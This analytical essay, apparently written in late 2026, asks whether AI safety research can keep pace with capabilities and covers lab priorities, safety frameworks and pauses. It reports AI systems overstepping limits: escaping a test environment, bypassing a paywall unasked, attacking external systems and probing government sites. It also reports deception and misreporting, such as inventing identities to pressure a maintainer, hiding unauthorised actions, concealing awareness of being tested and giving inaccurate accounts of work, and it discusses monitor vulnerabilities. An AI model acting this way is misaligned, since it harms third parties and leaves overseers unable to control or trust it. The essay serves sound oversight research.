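The most hopeful reply is that the same tools speed up both safety and capabilities research. Because the horizon's doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6, safety teams would have to finish their projects in about half the time to keep the horizon from growing more during each project than it used to.

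An experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) came close to that figure. It randomly assigned people to use either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model for a particular purpose, and safety researchers do it constantly.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot was small, and because it compared a newer model with an older one, the gain over working with no AI could be larger.

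Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that the gain at Anthropic must be much larger. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if the extra speed comes from research alone, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI must have multiplied the labour by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raised Cotra's rough estimate to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimated their own gain at about twelve times.

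The same reasoning is surprisingly favourable to safety research. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so extra labour should speed it up more. With equal weights on labour and computing power, ten times the labour makes research 10^0.5, or 3.2, times as fast, and a 12-month project takes under four months. With an illustrative weight of 0.8 on labour, research is 6.3 times as fast and the project takes about two months, which is less time than the horizon would take to double.

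This calculation has two weak points. It assumes that the whole project speeds up and that AI is as good at safety research as at capabilities research.

Suppose half of a 12-month project is coding and experiments, and the other half is choosing the question, interpreting results and getting the product teams to adopt the method. If AI makes the first half ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the second, the project takes 6.6 months. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in that time, which is far less than the tenfold growth over 12 months but still more than 12-month projects faced under the old trend. Judging by Shah's account of how hard it is to change Gemini, adoption could easily become the slowest part. A lab could shorten it by testing changes automatically or by giving safety fixes priority over features.

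The evidence on how well AI can do safety research is discouraging, though it is improving. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a core part of safety work, and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful. Yet they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The bar is presumably set below real usefulness. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill that alignment research needs when experiments can't settle a disagreement.

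Other tests support this. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. It warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

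Capabilities research has an advantage over safety research because its results are easier to check. When an AI writes a change meant to make a model better at coding, researchers can test whether the coding score rises. An AI-written argument that a model is safe can be wrong without anything visibly breaking, and if the AI that wrote it is misaligned, the error may be deliberate. People therefore have to check automated safety research more carefully, and even if AI makes the research ten times faster, they won't be able to check it ten times faster.

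As of late 2026, the evidence suggests that AI already usefully speeds up the engineering in safety research but contributes much less to the judgement. It helps a great deal with building a monitor, but less with working out whether a very capable model could deceive that monitor, which critics think is the more important problem.

### Safe enough at each step

Defenders of lab work also say that critics are wrong to demand a finished theory of alignment today, because each model needs only safeguards good enough for that model, and the next can have better ones when it arrives. On this view, growth in the horizon during a project matters only if it takes models past what the existing safeguards can handle.

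METR's agreement that risk from Anthropic's July models was low supports this reply. The safeguards did not have to be very good, because the models could not yet do the worst things. Other results from 2026 show a smaller safety margin. A version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped a controlled test environment in April, according to The Next Web. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the version running up to July 21. OpenAI said it had patched the ones that affected its live system, but METR had not verified this. People discovered these failures in time to respond, which is how a step-by-step approach is supposed to work.

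At Anthropic, much of this checking already depends on AI. In August 2026 the company's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of them. IT之家 reported that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and that around 50 of these reach a human reviewer. This uses reviewers' limited time well if those 50 are the ones that most need review, but people would probably never see a model's worst behaviour if the model learned to keep it out of that group.

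The step-by-step approach also has to succeed many times in a row. If each new generation had a 95% chance of adequate safeguards, independently of the others, the chance of getting through ten generations without a lapse would be about 60%. Most lapses would be survivable, as the ones so far have been. The approach fails if a lapse involves a model that can do something people cannot undo. Evan Hubinger was referring to models of that kind when he said that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. "Good enough for now" is a fair defence of the work done up to 2026, but a much weaker one for a period in which models improve 32-fold, by METR's measure, during a single 18-month project.

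### What carries over to the next model

If safety methods last for several generations of models, the arithmetic is much less alarming. An 18-month project that produces a method that works for five years is worth doing even if the horizon grows enormously in the meantime.

METR's time-horizon measurements are an example. METR designed the method by March 2025, and it still works in late 2026, but the tasks have become outdated much faster. METR revised them in January 2026 and had to add much longer ones by November because the best models were becoming too capable for the old set. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. Some safety work probably becomes outdated in the same way. The idea of testing a monitor against a deliberately uncooperative model should last, while any particular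 monitor or test may need replacing every few months. Replacing these takes far less work than starting again, but the lab has to keep paying people to do it.

A safety method can also stop working without anyone noticing. If models learn to recognise a test, a possibility Anthropic raised in its August risk report, the test will still produce a score, and the score may even improve.

Labs also commonly present each new model as better than the last at following instructions. This plausibly prevents some accidents caused by incompetence, but a model can understand an instruction and still go beyond it. Anthropic said that Claude bypassed a paywall to collect Georgia vote counts during an internal statistics project, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic also said that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer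 into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny reported both cases, which took more skill than an earlier model would have had.

Two incidents can't show whether such behaviour is becoming more or less common per task. Even a falling rate might not be enough to reduce the number of incidents. If a new model oversteps half as often as the old one but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises fivefold.

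### What would show the gap widening or closing

The best single measure would be how long a lab takes, after first seeing a problem, to get a working safeguard onto its live systems, compared with how long the horizon takes to double. If that lag fell from 12 months to 4 while the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about 2.2-fold during each fix instead of 10-fold, and safety work would be catching up. If the lag stayed at 12 months and the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, the horizon would grow 28-fold during each fix.

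Labs could test whether safety methods carry over to new models by keeping a monitor unchanged, running it on each new generation with planted bad behaviour, and publishing how much it caught. A steady catch rate would count strongly against the critics, while a sharp fall with every generation would mean that safety teams were spending much of their time replacing existing tools.

The main sign of progress in automated safety research would be specialists starting to use tests and ideas that AI produced. METR found no useful designs, so even a modest share of useful ones in 2027 would be a real change. Anthropic could also publish its 26% estimate separately for safety and capabilities research. If AI came to lead half of the capabilities work but only a tenth of the safety work, the tools would be widening the gap between them.

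Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators from several outside organisations monitor its published measurements, which would make the figures easier to trust. METR planned to check the split of computing power between capabilities and safety during its autumn assessment, but Anthropic dropped that part before METR reached a conclusion.

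## Which safety projects get people and computing power

Labs divide computing power between capabilities and safety, a split METR did not get to check at Anthropic. They also have to choose among safety projects, which determines whether researchers spend a year on the current chatbot's weaknesses or on the safety of systems much smarter than people. A lab can choose badly even if its safety teams have plenty of computing power.

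### How a project wins support

Safety researchers need colleagues' time and computing power to pursue an idea, and the company rations both. A manager with room for one project might have to choose between studying how a model's aims could change as it becomes more capable and stopping the current model from helping people write malware. The malware project has a deadline, customers who will notice the result, and a score that should improve within weeks. The study of aims might produce a paper in a year, and nobody knows whether the paper will matter. A sensible manager will often choose the malware project. Researchers see what gets approved, and next time they propose something closer to the product or describe the same idea in terms of the product.

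An invented example shows how quickly this could compound. Half of all proposals concern current products and half concern future systems, and managers approve 60% of the product proposals and 20% of the others. Product work then makes up 75% of approved projects. If researchers copy that mix in their next proposals, product work makes up 90% of approvals in the second round and 96% in the third, although nobody has banned long-term work. Real researchers adapt their proposals less readily than this, and some managers protect long-term projects, so any real drift would be slower.

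Leo Gao of OpenAI described something similar in a 2025 comment on a forum post, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. Gao wrote that people get promotions and resources for doing things that are "obviously useful for the company", and that alignment work gets "a huge boost" if someone can argue it will improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing safety failure in OpenAI's current model. Gao thought this strongly shaped what people chose to work on, and probably explained why so much research applies the vocabulary of alignment to GPT-5 rather than to a future general intelligence.

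This is one insider's judgement about one company, and Gao introduced it as a guess and gave no figures. It was also a mild criticism. Gao thought that a company has to reward usefulness or it will waste its resources and fail, that the same pressure had hampered abstract capabilities research, and that people are fairly lucky industry pays for any abstract research. Long-term alignment work may therefore lose out more because it is speculative than because it is about safety. But Gao mentioned an exception for research that fits the company's accepted roadmap to general AI, and speculative capabilities projects presumably qualify more easily than alignment projects do.

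Anthropic openly combines safety research with product work. According to its *Alignment* page, the alignment team studies the risks of AI models and also develops the "ideal persona" for Claude. *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people and uses the findings to "improve our models and products". This combination could help safety research reach the product, which Rohin Shah described as the hard part at Google DeepMind. But it also gives the same researchers a product to improve, and a team page can't show which job takes priority when there is time for only one.

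### The promise of 20%

OpenAI once tried to shield long-term research from this competition. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over those four years.

OpenAI's promise was smaller than it sounded, because a fifth of its July 2023 computing power is a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, a team that received the full fifth from the start would have had 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three. The wording also left open how much the team would receive each year.

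Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, even though the team's usage never came near the share it had been promised. Fortune's sources, about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned that month, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

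Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike soon joined Anthropic to work on similar problems.

Product pressure may not be the whole explanation. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, days before Altman returned, so the team may have lost standing for reasons unrelated to its research. Even so, the team did not get the chips it asked for despite having a public promise and a co-founder in charge, and few safety projects will start in a stronger position.

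### OpenAI's later safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since. In October 2024, as Miles Brundage left the company, it disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very capable AI. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team created in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission.

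In a larger change in July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new role of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

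The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team later that month, weeks after the company's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The OECD's summary treated the closure as fact. But an OpenAI spokesperson said "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", according to an update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which had first repeated the Financial Times's account. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

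Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, they all report to Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree partly about whether this still counts as a team. Constantin thought the important loss was that no single team now considers all these subjects together, while OpenAI could answer that Jain does.

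Putting safety under research could help or hurt safety staff. A research executive can get a safety method into the next training run faster than an outside team could, and can give it computing power without negotiating with another department. But that executive is also responsible for how good the next model is, and when a separate safety team is refused chips, the leaders above both teams at least know about the request. OpenAI has not published the staffing and computing budgets from before and after July that would show which effect was larger.

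OpenAI did approve at least one compute-intensive safety project in 2026, the new monitoring, which has an overhead of about 20%. The match with the 2023 figure is a coincidence, since the overhead is presumably a share of the work being monitored and not of everything the company runs. The monitoring covers models that OpenAI already uses, and The Next Web reported on it in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, so it is the kind of work Gao expected to get a boost. The Superalignment team, by contrast, was studying systems that did not exist yet.

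### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some alignment work clearly meets Gao's other condition, improving capabilities. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After pretraining, a language model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and choose the better ones. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Raters can reward the model for refusing to help build a bomb, but they also reward clear, relevant and correct answers, which makes the model more useful.

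In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested RLHF, an alignment method, on requests like those the company's customers sent. Raters preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, RLHF improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT later that year.

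Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in a January 2023 essay, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano argued that people can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have put the basic solution into practice. Christiano thought the research had only a small effect on the AI race because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it mattered more to their revenue. Avoiding RLHF might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump when they found out.

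Critics replied by pointing to ChatGPT, which drew money and rivals into the industry within months. These critics think RLHF did much to make ChatGPT good enough to sell. If they are right, the method's biggest effect so far may have been to speed up the AI race.

Christiano's point about imitation is a good answer to this, since a chatbot trained only to copy good answers might have set off much the same boom. The claim that companies would have developed RLHF anyway is a weaker defense of safety researchers because, if it is true, they deserve less credit for making models better behaved as well as less blame for ChatGPT. The main benefit of their work would then be having learned early where the method fails.

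Critics of safety work inside labs have the same worry about other projects. A test for dangerous capabilities also gives engineers a score to raise, and a researcher who understands how a network works may see how to build a cheaper one. It is hard to know how much this has happened, because labs have little reason to publish it.

### When a safety score mostly measures capability

If the same training makes a model safer and more capable, a lab can easily mistake one improvement for the other, or advertise one as the other. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how far common safety benchmarks allowed this. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

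They started with 26 chat models and 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. After putting every benchmark on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. In symbols:

capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

*B* is the table of scaled scores, with a row for each model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights. The capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and they treated anything below 40% as low. They repeated the comparison with the computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for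 21 of the models.

Two of the benchmarks measure how much people like a model's answers, which researchers often use as a stand-in for alignment. MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, correlated 78.7% with capabilities and 79.8% with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models, the correlations were 62.1% and 61.5%. A lab could therefore expect to improve both "alignment" scores just by training a bigger model.

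Ren and colleagues compared these figures with 67.5%, the average correlation between pairs of capabilities benchmarks. That comparison is a little unfair, because a benchmark usually correlates more strongly with a combined score than with another single benchmark. The 71% figure implies that a typical capabilities benchmark should correlate at roughly 84% with the combined score. MT-Bench comes close to that, so it behaves almost like an ordinary capabilities test. Chatbot Arena falls further short, and with only 26 models, its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

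A correlation across models also can't show what any particular safety method does. Companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety training, in which case the two scores would rise together even if safety training alone raised one of them. And few people who fear misaligned superintelligence would accept a popularity vote as a test for it. The result applies to these measures on 2024 models, and doesn't show that alignment research in general is just capabilities research.

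A lab manager who judges a safety team by a score that rises with every larger model will credit the team with progress it didn't make. When dividing the budget, the manager may then pass over a team whose score on a harder measure hasn't improved. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capabilities, and recommended reporting the correlation for new safety benchmarks.

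Being able to monitor a model's written reasoning is important for safety, but by late 2026 this was getting harder as models improved. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A lab can't expect this problem to go away with its next, larger model, so by the standard of *Safetywashing* there is a strong case for assigning safety staff to it.

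### Interpretability with an 18-month limit

Lindsey gives this loss of visibility as one reason for changing the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science. Its priorities now include catching bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

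Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking". The old aim had also proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was starting to work. Anthropic now runs monitors based on this kind of translation, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

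Natural language autoencoders are an example of the tools this shift can produce. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The first turns a snapshot of the target model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the snapshot. Training doesn't directly reward honest or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods.

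Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's August risk report warned about this weakness in safety testing, which matters for far more than one product.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved a year earlier from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that stand directly in the way of advanced AI going well, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named Anthropic's work on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests as one influence on the decision.

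### Commercial capture or sensible triage

A critic could argue that the companies' short-term needs have taken over this research. Two labs that sell AI models have moved their most curiosity-driven safety researchers onto problems with those models. An attack by Claude on somebody's server is the kind of embarrassing failure that Gao said attracts support. An 18-month limit also tends to exclude research that would mainly be useful for systems several generations away.

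The other reading is triage, choosing the most urgent problems when there isn't time for all of them. An AI that attacks real systems and hides its actions is both dangerous and embarrassing, so labs would fund work on it under either reading. Lindsey's reasons are therefore weaker evidence for triage than they first appear. DeepMind's similar decision doesn't show which reading is right either, because Google faces many of the same commercial pressures.

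Redwood Research, a nonprofit with no product to protect, chose to work on AI control, which suggests that people worried about catastrophe can arrive at near-term work without commercial pressure. The problems Anthropic's team chose also seem likely to get worse as models improve, and one of them, models recognizing tests without revealing it, undermines the company's case that its models are safe. Triage is therefore a more convincing explanation than capture for this team's choices. Capture fits Superalignment better, because OpenAI promised resources to long-term research and then reportedly refused them.

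Anthropic hasn't abandoned the older programme either. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) examines a single-layer network, too small to use as a product, to find out which of its internal connections are useful and which are irrelevant or harmful side effects. The paper doesn't include how many people or chips Anthropic still gives to research like this, which would be better evidence than the fact that the research continues.

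People deciding which research to support can also be wrong about which work is hopeless. The ambitious interpretability programme stalled partly because many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. A famous unit in one older image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread this evidence. Almost none of the units in that model's last layer made sense, but after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. Cammarata also says that researchers can now understand most units in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

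Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and Turner and colleagues still start from the older view. If Cammarata is right, the labs turned away from full understanding just as it was becoming practical. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A chief executive might want to understand networks to make them safer, cheaper or better, so his interest is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one.

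Some researchers object to choosing projects by their expected payoff. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that this approach steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Another commenter agreed that discoveries often come from curiosity, but asked whether it had also driven AI progress and so helped create the danger.

Long projects are at a disadvantage when a lab sets priorities, even if nobody is thinking about sales. METR's measurements suggest that capabilities are growing so fast that a research lead might give a five-year project a one-in-five chance of being ready before it is needed. To compete with a project certain to finish in time, it would have to be five times as valuable, and few researchers can show that about work they haven't done yet. A lab that wants such work would have to reserve people and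 chips for it in advance and keep them on it when the next incident occurs.

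## How safety findings stop or limit a model

The response to a safety finding depends on who sees it, who can act on it and what the company's rules require. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that covers some of these points. Most staff who run the tests can only advise. Some at OpenAI can now halt suspicious activity inside the company without first persuading an executive, but this power does not extend to release decisions.

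### From a test result to a decision

At OpenAI, the chief executive or an appointee accepts or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release even if the company's rules allowed it. But the committee's members are directors who depend on staff and executives to tell them what the tests found.

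Outsiders often see the findings only after the company has made its decision. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it released the model. Six days later it expanded the limitations section, adding that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. Customers can use that warning, but it came too late for outsiders to argue for delaying the release.

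At Anthropic, staff write system cards for new models and periodic risk reports. Under the policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards. The board oversees them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses some of the directors. But the founders hold a special class of share. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust would take control only once enough founders had left.

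The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Staff run tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must judge it adequate before the model's general release. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

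The nearest thing to a staff veto is a rule OpenAI introduced after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

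This reverses the usual burden of proof. To delay a release, a tester has to persuade executives that the model is dangerous, whereas activity that sets off this alarm should stop unless somebody shows that it is harmless. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI says only that it expects the teams to carry it out, so the rule still relies on people to act.

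### How far the frameworks bind a company

Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises, and much of their content is still voluntary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It sets public goals in areas such as security and alignment and will grade itself against them, but it states that they are not hard commitments.

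Anthropic defends this by arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, they would let less careful rivals set the pace and would lose their own ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund thought it better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, though they noted that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

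California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises. OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) leaves practices that go beyond the law to its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic deals with California's definitions in a separate compliance framework. The most ambitious promises are therefore probably the hardest to enforce.

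### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

A test of how these rules work came on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its own research had met one of the policy's thresholds. The threshold concerns AI that automates or dramatically speeds up the work of top research teams. Anthropic treats it as met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
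- It observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

Progress counts as doubled only if it is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

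"Double" here means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which together equal a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year. That is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

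Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the company's research is going.

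METR calculated from the unredacted August risk report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, which was already close to the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by mid-July. The forecasts behind the November decision are harder to check because Anthropic has not specified which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from publishing some of the forecasts.

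Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop training, slow down or hold back a model. The policy commits the company to five kinds of work:

1. Carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-funded attackers.
2. Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats from both employees and models.
3. Assess Claude's alignment systematically, using interpretability and adversarial tests to check its own auditing methods.
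4. Get better at finding ways round its safeguards than all the outside participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.
5. Publish its progress and findings in risk reports, subject to review by at least one outside expert.

These are substantial projects, and the records could give safety staff far more to inspect. The industry recommendations contain the harder demands, including a strong argument that no employee, including the chief executive, could use the models to help cause a catastrophe, and that no one has trained the models, deliberately or by accident, to have dangerous goals. Anthropic has not promised to make those arguments on its own. A researcher who proved that the company had crossed this threshold would therefore get more monitoring and safety work, but not a pause.

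Anthropic may still tighten the rule. 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the company was considering a policy update to preserve human control of AI research. In November, Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news was in a document for investors, and a company can be liable for misleading investors. Anthropic had warned on 26 October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later added that this had already happened. The safety policy defined "significant acceleration", but securities law may have been a bigger reason than the policy that Anthropic published the finding when it did.

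### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

Cases in which a lab gave something up are better evidence of staff influence than written rules are. For each case, it helps to ask whether safety staff raised the matter, whether the company lost anything by the decision, and whether fear of liability, regulators or bad publicity would have led to the same decision anyway. Nobody can answer the last question with certainty, but it helps to know what outsiders knew at the time, because they can't press a company to act on a test result they haven't seen.

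OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the release, and OpenAI confirmed this to Reuters (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, such as being less lazy, but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The model also gave users inaccurate accounts of its work. It tended to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

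Safety staff clearly raised the concerns about this model. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) attributes the cancellation to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, and Jain's account fits that. OpenAI has not published the recommendation to its leadership, so outsiders can't tell whether executives accepted the finding at once or needed persuading.

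Because of the decision, OpenAI lost weeks of sales and some of the work that had gone into the finished model. The news broke the day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. But OpenAI didn't lose the whole generation, because it kept the underlying base model for future versions of GPT-6. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Outside pressure was unusually strong that week. OpenAI had just paused training because of other incidents, and on the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. In simulations, Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Releasing a more deceptive successor a few days later would have looked very bad.

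Even so, embarrassment alone probably wouldn't have made OpenAI stop GPT-6.1. Outsiders hadn't seen the model's scores, and OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra on sale despite the institute's findings. Most likely, the testers gave executives the reason to stop, and the recent incidents made executives more willing to accept it. If so, the tests were necessary but might not have been enough without those incidents.

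### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI first paused work in July, after the Hugging Face attack. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually restored the work. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August, its largest planned run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models to gather evidence that the safeguards worked.

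OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Safety researchers gained relative to other researchers because OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first.

An attack on another company would have put pressure on OpenAI whatever its safety staff thought, so some pause was likely. Staff more plausibly influenced the length and scope of the response. A company worried only about its image could have fixed the vulnerability and resumed. OpenAI's second stated reason for slowing down was preliminary evidence from its own tests that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

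A second pause followed on 25 September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. Stanciuc described the pause more narrowly, as covering the training that lets the most capable models use tools.

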